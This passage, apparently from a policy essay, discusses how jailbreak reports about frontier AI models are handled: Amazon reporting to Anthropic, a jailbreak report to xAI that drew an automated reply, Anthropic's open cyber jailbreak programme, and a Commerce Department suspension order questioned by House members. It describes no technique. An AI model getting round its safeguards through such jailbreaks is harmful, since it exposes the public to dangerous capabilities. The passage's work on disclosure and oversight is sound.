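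Amazon is also a very unusual finder. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its chief executive could reach the Treasury Secretary the same day. When Barton-Cooper told xAI about a jailbreak that he considered far more dangerous, he got an automated reply. Without an agreed procedure, the response to a report can depend more on who sends it than on what it contains.

The episode gives developers mixed incentives. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models. That gives them a reason to take the next report seriously, but also a reason to keep reports from the government, for instance by binding finders to confidentiality. Anthropic did the opposite by running an open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable, though not for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons.

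The suspension is also relevant to the argument about authority, because the Commerce Department had a better claim to legal authority than any private finder. Yet it gave Anthropic less notice than Project Zero gives a software vendor, and no written reasons. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent and fair statutory process. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and what would get the order lifted. They also asked whether Anthropic had been told the facts and given a chance to fix the flaw before the order arrived.
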